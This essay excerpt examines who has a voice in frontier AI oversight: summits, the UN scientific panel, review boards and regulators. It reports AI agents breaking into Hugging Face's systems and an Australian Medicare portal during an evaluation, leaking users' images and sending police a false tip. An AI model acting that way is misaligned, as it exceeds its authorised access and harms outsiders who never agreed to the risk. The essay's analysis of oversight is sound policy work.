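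Australia may go furthest, because its government said in November 2026 that it planned mandatory protections for frontier AI and a regulator to oversee them. A government can require a public regulator to consult the public before setting a threshold, hear complaints and publish its reasons, while a private authority would have to choose to do so. Until the government specifies which models the rules would cover, people can't tell which releases they could complain about, even if the final law gives them a right to complain.

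### Two victims without a seat

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June, Fladgate reports, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, at least twelve weeks later.

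Neither victim had a seat on any of the bodies that oversaw OpenAI's models, and a seat on a release board might not have helped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so there was no release for such a board to review. To protect outsiders from this kind of harm, reviewers would need some say over how a developer tests its models as well as when it releases them.

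The June executive order comes closest to giving likely victims some standing before they are harmed. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. A participating hospital could fix its systems before an attacker or a stray AI agent found the flaw, but the scheme would not let it object to a release or a risky test.

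Both victims had considerable power to respond after the harm. Hugging Face is well known in the industry and could get the public's attention immediately. Australia's government could question the company and propose a law, and its plans for mandatory protections followed within two months of the disclosure. Other pressures were also building, so the breach may not have been decisive.

Most potential victims are much weaker. OpenAI's agents also leaked users' images onto other companies' websites, according to Fladgate, and the Associated Press describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Reporters wouldn't come to a press conference called by the person in a leaked photograph. Someone wrongly named to the police might never find out that software was responsible, and people can't use a right to complain if they don't know that anything has happened.

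Two groups are now considering how companies should report such incidents: SAFA's working group and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the Force has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts its deadline in early 2027. For absent parties, the most important decision is who receives the reports. European data protection law is one precedent. A company that loses personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If AI developers have to report only to a standards body they run, the next victim may again be the first to notice an incident.

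## Records of AI summits and United Nations bodies

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, but their models affect people everywhere. Governments have discussed these effects at AI summits since 2023, and in 2025 the United Nations created two bodies of its own. These summits and bodies include far more countries than any committee in California or Washington.

### What companies promised in Seoul

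The summits have influenced safety frameworks mainly through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, along with Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

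A few signatories already had safety frameworks, so the commitments mainly spread an existing practice. Others missed the Paris summit deadline and faced no penalty, because the commitments are voluntary.

The companies also kept control of the thresholds, which they agreed to set with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. For most of the largest developers, the home government is that of the US. The commitments don't entitle Kenya's government to be consulted, even though a cyberattack that uses an American model could hit a hospital in Nairobi. The signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and the public help assess their models' risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by saying so.

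Two years later, developers still defined these thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Seoul text may have had more effect by influencing later rules, since California's law and the EU's code call for similar documents. But lawmakers could also have taken the idea from the companies' own frameworks.

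### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The government's list of participants included research and advocacy groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the main British and American union federations, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and developers discussed testing models before release, and the published list for that session includes no civil society organisation.

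Later hosts were more open, as Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, though their impact varied and organisers restricted access to the main summit. Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, India's government set up working groups and accredited events that outsiders organised. It also put civil society sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public. One side event, which Hickok and colleagues helped to run, drew more than 400 people from universities, campaign groups, companies and governments.

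Civil society groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Hosts increasingly invite campaigners to speak on panels, but rarely let them set the agenda or take part in decisions.

More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. Hickok and colleagues welcome its attention to wider access to AI, but object that it doesn't address human rights or provide a way to track its voluntary promises. A text that so many governments can sign is likely to omit anything an important government opposes. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

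Hickok and colleagues want more access for groups like their own, and they judge influence mostly from procedure, without comparing drafts of the declaration. However, they say wider participation helped bring equity and sovereignty into the discussions, so outsiders may have somewhat influenced what was discussed, even if not what was decided.

The summits also have no secretariat and no settled way of choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit. A small group in Lagos therefore has to find out whom to lobby each time the host changes.

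### Forty experts from 37 countries

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They publish an annual report, and short briefs when they see a need.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Euronews reported. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two members of any nationality. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher,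 a physician, an economist and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs it with Yoshua Bengio.

Nationality is a poor guide to where the panel's members work. Only two are American, but at least ten work for American universities or companies, according to the profiles in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Of the eight members from African countries, four have university posts in Europe or North America. These four may know their home countries' problems very well, but counting members by nationality exaggerates how much the panel draws on institutions outside rich countries. No profile mentions a job at a trade union or consumer organisation.

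The seats are also unpaid, as the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* stated. In its first three months, the panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. If the online meetings lasted two hours each, attending them all would have taken about three working weeks. A professor or a Google researcher can often do this work on salary, but a nurse would usually have to do it unpaid.

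Developing countries wanted more control over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 of them, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution was vague and, unlike the arrangements for the UN's climate science panel, did not have an assembly of governments set the rules.

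The 134 countries could have outvoted everyone else, but the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so a determined minority could hold out. Without agreement there would have been no panel, and countries with little AI expertise of their own probably had the most to lose from that. When the United States opposed the list of members six months later, the Assembly voted and the United States lost. This large group of weaker states appears to have made concessions under consensus that it might have avoided in a vote, although the two disputes were about different things and the bloc may have preferred a compromise to a panel that rich countries would refuse to fund.

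### The minimum they all agree on

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The disclaimer in its first report, released on 1 July 2026, describes a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this approach. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel played down its members' disagreements when it should have made them visible. They misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which, unlike the real wording, implies that every member disagreed with something. Their main complaint doesn't depend on the misquotation. They want the panel to publish how much agreement counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

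At the launch, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that the members had built "toward the center", but also that the result was "the minimum we all agree on". The center of a group's views and the minimum its members all agree on can be very different. Suppose 39 members rate a danger at 60 out of 100 and one rates it at 20. The middle view is 60, but the highest rating that all 40 would accept is 20. If the panel publishes only the 20, governments can't tell whether every member chose it. If it also publishes the spread of views, they can, and no member has to give way.

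Aiming for a minimum could also let a member who works for a developer water down a warning. That doesn't seem to have happened on the largest questions, since the report warns that a few firms hold too much power and that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to everyday harms, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They ask how the panel chose its priorities, but don't question those members' integrity.

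Other critics object to what the members did agree on. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in treats a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model. The difference matters because a faulty model calls for better technical controls, while careless conduct may entitle victims to damages. However, the brief does discuss liability and attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", so the dispute is largely about emphasis.

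### Donors and employers

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of technology wealth, support the panel. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions for this support and no declarations of individual members' interests. They say the public can't rule out capture without more information, though this isn't evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues disclose an interest of their own, since Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

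Some panel members' interests are already public. Four members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and Russia's member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over Russia's nominee when the Assembly appointed the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

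The UN says members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They also promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and UN officials don't review or approve their findings. These protections are useful, but outsiders can't check declarations that only officials see.

On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement described in the headline does not mean the UN accepted that the conflicts changed a finding. A shared donor is usually a weaker tie than a salary, and it was always public that the panel included company employees. Researchers could compare the votes of drug committee members with and without company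 ties, but nobody can do the same for this panel unless it records who supported which finding.

### The Global Dialogue and the AI for Good commission

At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa said the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

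The same UN resolution created the Dialogue, which is open to every member state, with companies, academics and civil society also taking part. This is a real change in who has a seat. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, have no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts the UN process with June's G7 meeting, where heads of state sat with technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. (She heads the Partnership on AI and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety.)

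The panel leaves recommendations on release review to the Dialogue, but the Dialogue can't require a review. The United Nations describes it as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. The Dialogue next meets in New York in 2027, and developers will have released several generations of models by then.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had convened a much smaller group, the AI for Good Global Commission, which was due to hold its first meeting in the same city the day after the Dialogue closed. Its co-chairs were Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams, a progressive news site relaying a report by Axios, listed the members announced by early July. They included executives or founders from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, the president of Estonia, and policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia,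 Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Benioff said the commission would include people who "represent communities", but nobody on that first list came from a civil society organisation or a union.

The executives on the commission can order their own companies to do what they agree to, which no delegate to the Dialogue can. A minister from Namibia may therefore get more from an hour with them than from two days in a hall with 193 delegations, though she would still depend on their goodwill. The commission's announced subjects were AI infrastructure, health, education, food security, disaster response, and trust and safety. They did not include individual releases.

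### Wide membership and concentrated decisions

The UN spreads seats far more widely than the industry spreads its work. The first two rows of this table use the panel's figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Members of the UN panel, by nationality | 5% | 5% | 90% |
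| Votes in the General Assembly | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

There is no good evidence yet that the seats in the lower half of the table give other countries influence over the decisions behind the upper half. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models, and they decide what to release within their own governments' limits. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, a US export-control order made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. One government made that decision for users in every other country, and the UN had no part in it.

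The panel could still help indirectly. Most governments lack the staff to judge a frontier model, and a ministry in Dakar, for example, could cite a shared assessment when a developer says a product is safe. But much of the panel's evidence comes from developers, who choose most of what outsiders see, and wider membership doesn't change that.

Countries without frontier developers control access to their own markets, and a company that hopes to sell to a billion people has reason to listen to their government. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN may be weakening this leverage by encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI quickly with private investment. A country whose hospitals and tax office depend on one company's models can't easily threaten to shut that company out.

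On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres drew attention to their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The proposal is so far only to explore the idea, but if the institution were created, a joint refusal by those countries to buy models it hadn't verified would be a more credible threat than one country's refusal and would give developers a strong reason to cooperate.

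## The case for narrow membership and the limits of analogy

Most of the evidence that mixed bodies neglect their weaker members comes from village councils, timber-labelling schemes, hospital ethics boards and the like. Nobody appears to have compared the release decisions of a narrow AI board with those of a mixed one. Applying the evidence to frontier AI therefore requires checking whether the conditions that deprived weaker members of influence elsewhere also exist in AI review bodies.

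Some problems that multi-stakeholder bodies face in other fields probably also apply to frontier AI review. A member who hesitates to interrupt a surgeon will also hesitate to interrupt an engineer, and a patients' association still has to pay for its delegate. Other problems may not apply. Talks over a palm oil standard can last for years, so a company can wait until campaigners run out of money. A company can't do that in a month-long release review, though a month may also be too short for a union to consult its members.

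Supporters of small expert bodies can also argue that frontier AI is a special case because the technical details are dangerous, decisions are urgent, few people can judge the evidence, and a catastrophe would affect everyone. If they are right, it may be reasonable to leave out hospitals and unions, even if leaving out villagers is unfair in forestry.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

A reviewer who examines a model's skill at cyberattacks may see working attacks on software that hospitals still use, and each additional reviewer could leak them. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 4.9% for a board of five and 22% for a board of 25.

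This is a good reason to limit who sees the attacks, but members can decide many things without seeing them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls. For decades the US government has published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A review body could likewise publish the level of capability that triggers a review, and members without security clearance could debate that level. De Mooy also notes that the government hasn't published how it chose the organisations with approved access to restricted models in the summer of 2026. It could publish those criteria without revealing how to carry out an attack.

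A developer can aim to score just below a public threshold. Members who see only a summary may also endorse a conclusion they can't check, which is partly why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left the Global Network Initiative. One compromise is to let the outside members choose a single cleared adviser to read the files for them. Adding that adviser to the original five readers raises the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.9%.

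### Deciding within weeks

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cyberattacks led US officials to improvise regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A board that needed three months to hear from everyone would have been of little use in either case.

But a board can do much of the slow work before a model arrives. It can spend months deciding how much extra risk to hospitals it will tolerate and what evidence a developer must supply. Testers can then apply those rules in days. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects his standards body to update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. If outsiders could propose changes on the same schedule, they could influence later reviews without attending them.

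Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, agree that legislation is too slow to deal with AI on its own. They also want faster institutions, but with overseers who are independent of the companies and come from many regions and cultures. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, so they are recommending the kind of institution they belong to.

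Developers create some of the urgency themselves, since a company that wants a quick answer can hand over its model earlier. But in a real emergency, such as criminals already using a model to shut down hospitals, two or three people should be able to restrict the model that day and explain their decision to a wider board afterwards.

### Who can judge the evidence

Only a specialist can tell whether testers have found everything a model can do. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Those who stay in universities rely on companies for computing power, which affects the questions they ask.

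This scarcity is a reason to include experts, but it also makes a body made up only of experts harder to trust. Suppose four-fifths of the qualified people work for developers and a body picks five at random. The chance that developers employ most of the five is 94%. Excluding current employees would rule out many of the best candidates, and some of those left might hope for a job at a developer. Hassabis wants the body to rely less on the laboratories over time by writing tests that developers haven't seen and so can't train their models to pass.

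Experts' knowledge is also limited. An engineer who understands how a model finds a software flaw may not know how long a rural hospital takes to install the fix. Hospital staff shouldn't vote on whether her measurements are correct, but she can't supply what they know about their hospital.

### Does everyone face the same risk?

One argument for narrow membership is that an AI catastrophe could kill developers and their families along with everyone else. Industry experts would therefore already have every reason to be careful, and representatives of other groups would bring no new interests. This argument is most plausible for the worst outcomes.

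However, people who face the same danger may gain very different amounts from accepting it. Suppose that releasing a model a month early gives everyone an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, and that everyone would want at least $10 to accept a risk of that size. An executive whose shares would rise by $100,000 would accept it. A farmer who would save $2 on cheaper services would not. For small risks, a person who cares only about her own interests favours the early release if

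b > pV,

where b is her gain, p is the added chance of death and V is the value she puts on her own life (here $10 million). Even if p and V are the same for everyone, b is not.

Companies can also neglect risks that would ruin them. Seger and colleagues compare competition between AI laboratories with the cost-cutting at BP that is largely blamed for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars, but the risk of such a loss hadn't made the company careful enough.

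Lesser harms are spread less evenly. Seger and colleagues note that scams using cloned voices may affect some populations more than others. A bank with a security team can repair its systems sooner than a clinic with one part-time technician.

### Measuring a danger and accepting it

The case for a small expert body is much stronger when the question is what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a hospital's network, because that is a question of fact. Deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and who should bear it, also depends on values.

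Suppose testers estimate that a wide release would prevent 50 attacks a year on large companies, which would use the model to find and fix their own security flaws, but cause ten more a year on small clinics. Further testing might improve both estimates, but the board would still have to decide whether preventing the attacks on companies justifies the additional attacks on clinics.

Seger and colleagues list acceptable risk thresholds among the hard questions of value, alongside the meaning of fairness. Hassabis also writes that questions of value shouldn't be left to technologists alone, but he means questions that come after the technical problems, such as how people will find meaning in a world of plenty. The standards body he proposes would face a question of value at its first review, when it decided what score a model needs to pass.

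The two kinds of question aren't entirely separate, because somebody has to choose what to measure. Hassabis's proposed tests, for example, wouldn't measure job losses, so a union would have no figures on them to argue about. Affected groups therefore have good reason to want a say in choosing the tests, even if they leave the testing to specialists.

### Proposed review boards

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a board to advise developers on giving outside researchers access to their models. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages describing the access needed and the harm the work might do. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board's chairs would then recommend approving, rejecting or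 deferring it. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see whether it followed the board's advice.

The board's members would come from universities, companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues think that a board dominated by developers wouldn't earn the public's trust, while one without developers might get little done and lose touch with reality. They expect general norms to emerge from many decisions about particular researchers, models and kinds of access.

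Their proposal doesn't cover public product releases, so it isn't a plan for reviewing launches. It also works by application, so a hospital worried about a launch couldn't use it, having nothing to apply for. But the rule about disagreement could easily be applied to launch reviews. If a company had to disclose each time it overruled its reviewers, outsiders would at least know there had been a dispute.

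Members of an advisory board can also resign in protest. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) recounts how the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned en masse in 2022 because the company hadn't consulted it on plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Axon paused the project at about the same time, so the resignations may have helped, but members can only resign once. Yoshino and Lemos would give an oversight body stronger protection by letting it make some decisions that bind the company, giving it control of its own membership, and providing funding that the company couldn't take back.

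### Who chose the stakeholders?

Seger and colleagues also argue that conclusions reached through broad participation may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, because the participants have generally selected themselves. They use "legitimacy" to mean that people accept the process as fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. They think a representative panel chosen by lot has a stronger claim to legitimacy than multi-stakeholder or participatory methods alone.

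Advocates of narrow membership are right that a consumer group with 3,000 members can't claim to speak for 300 million users just because it accepted an invitation. But the same objection applies at least as much to a small expert body whose members the developers chose. Experts deserve deference on whether a model can write an attack, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide that clinics should bear the risk.

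Stricter criteria for who counts as a stakeholder may not narrow membership much. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines stakeholders as any groups whose welfare, rights, expertise or responsibilities a system's decision materially affects. The paper is about how a chatbot should handle difficult requests, where those groups might be a hospital's patients, its board and a contractor. Under the same definition, almost everyone would be a stakeholder in the release of a frontier model.

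A group needs a mandate to vote on a threshold that binds other people, but not to supply information. If a hospital association reports that its members take six weeks to install a security fix, the report is useful as long as the figure is right. A review body could therefore let self-selected groups give evidence and raise objections, and leave the threshold to a citizen panel or a legislature.

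### Rights to challenge a decision

A company that runs a consultation can choose the participants, narrow the question and ignore the answer. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public therefore needs ways to challenge decisions as well as ways to take part in them. The prospect of a challenge gives a company a reason to listen. Being able to challenge decisions also helps people whom nobody thought to invite, such as the victims of the 2026 breaches.

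For this to work, people must be able to act as a group. Most existing complaint procedures serve individuals, who often lack the time or money to use them. Cohen and Suzor also want to divide power among people who can check one another, such as auditors and safety staff whom the company can't easily dismiss. Challengers also need information from sources other than the company, and Cohen and Suzor suggest public incident reports and something like freedom-of-information requests. Within mixed bodies, they would consider letting members publish dissents and making the chair's position contestable.

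They give the example of Robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients. Complaints, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and Senate inquiries put pressure on the government. Still, the scheme lasted about four years, and hundreds of thousands of people had received demands by the time the government abandoned it in 2020.

Challenges after the fact therefore work best for harms that someone can stop or repair. They are a poor remedy if a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download. Courts also need a rule to enforce. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that wider rights to sue will achieve little unless the law limits how companies may deploy AI.

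For a small organisation, a right to object may still be more useful than a seat. If a board reviews 12 models a year and each review takes a member a week, a seat requires 12 weeks of work a year. A hospital association that objects only to the one model that worries it might spend two weeks.

### Leaving it to elected governments

An elected government has a better claim than any stakeholder group to set limits that bind everyone, and it can force developers to obey them. Some developers' leaders want a public authority involved. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes further and wants a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground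 aircraft.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can update their standards as AI changes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI would strengthen the government's testing centre, turn existing and pending state laws into federal law, and then stop states from setting their own rules. Developers would have one set of rules, but a union that failed to persuade the federal government could no longer seek rules from a state such as California.

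Seger and colleagues see an advantage in using existing legislatures and regulators, but point out that political disputes can stall them and that their authority ends at the border.

In practice, "the government" may also mean a few officials. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026 by a former White House staff member, argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary testing had become a licensing system. Nobody knew its requirements, and the officials in charge had too little technical experience. (The author adds that these aren't OpenAI's views, which suggests a tie to a company whose model the government was restricting at the time.)

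De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and clear outcomes, from official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Electing a government doesn't guarantee such a process. A law could do more to secure one by requiring officials to publish a draft threshold, accept objections from anyone and answer them before the reviews begin.

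### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a board has 30 days to review a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The developer wants to start selling access on day 31. The people who could help the board include an open-source maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after code that anyone can use for free.

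| Participant | What they could contribute | What they must see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security expert | How often the model produces a working attack, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse | The model with and without safeguards, the test logs and the attacks | Before release |
| Hospital | How long it takes to install fixes, and which machines it can't switch off | The kinds of software with flaws, how serious the flaws are and the planned release date | Before release |
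| Open-source maintainer | Whether the flaws are real, and how quickly she can fix them | Each flaw in her own project and how to reproduce it | Before release |
| Non-English-speaking user | Whether the safeguards and warnings work in her language | The finished product, and a way to report problems in her language | Usually after release |

Suppose the tests find 60 real flaws in one widely used project, and its maintainer can fix five a week. She will have fixed about 21 after 30 days and all 60 after 12 weeks. The hospital then takes six weeks to install the last fixes, so it remains exposed until the end of week 18. If the developer paid three more people to work at her pace, the four of them would finish in three weeks, and the hospital would be protected after nine.

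The security expert could measure the model perfectly without knowing these figures, but she could get them by phone, so the board doesn't have to give the hospital or the maintainer a seat just to learn them. A seat matters more when members disagree about the release date. The developer wants to release in the fifth week, and the hospital wants to wait until the tenth. Whether the hospital can insist on waiting depends on the fallback, as it did for the board of ten.

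The hospital can plan its repairs without seeing any attacks. The maintainer needs to see only the flaws in her own code, so a leak from her would expose only that project.

The user's input can usually wait until after release if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can then improve the safeguards at any time. Suppose the safeguards block 99% of requests for attacks in English but only 90% in Quechua. A request in Quechua would be ten times as likely to succeed, and criminals anywhere could use a translator to exploit the gap. Liang and colleagues suggest that users publicly report failures to developers, as programmers report bugs. Here the user should report the problem privately first, because criminals could learn from a public report which language to use.

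One user can't represent everyone who doesn't use English, so the board would need to pay testers in many languages. If the developer plans to publish the model for download, this testing has to happen before release, because the developer can't recall a weak version.
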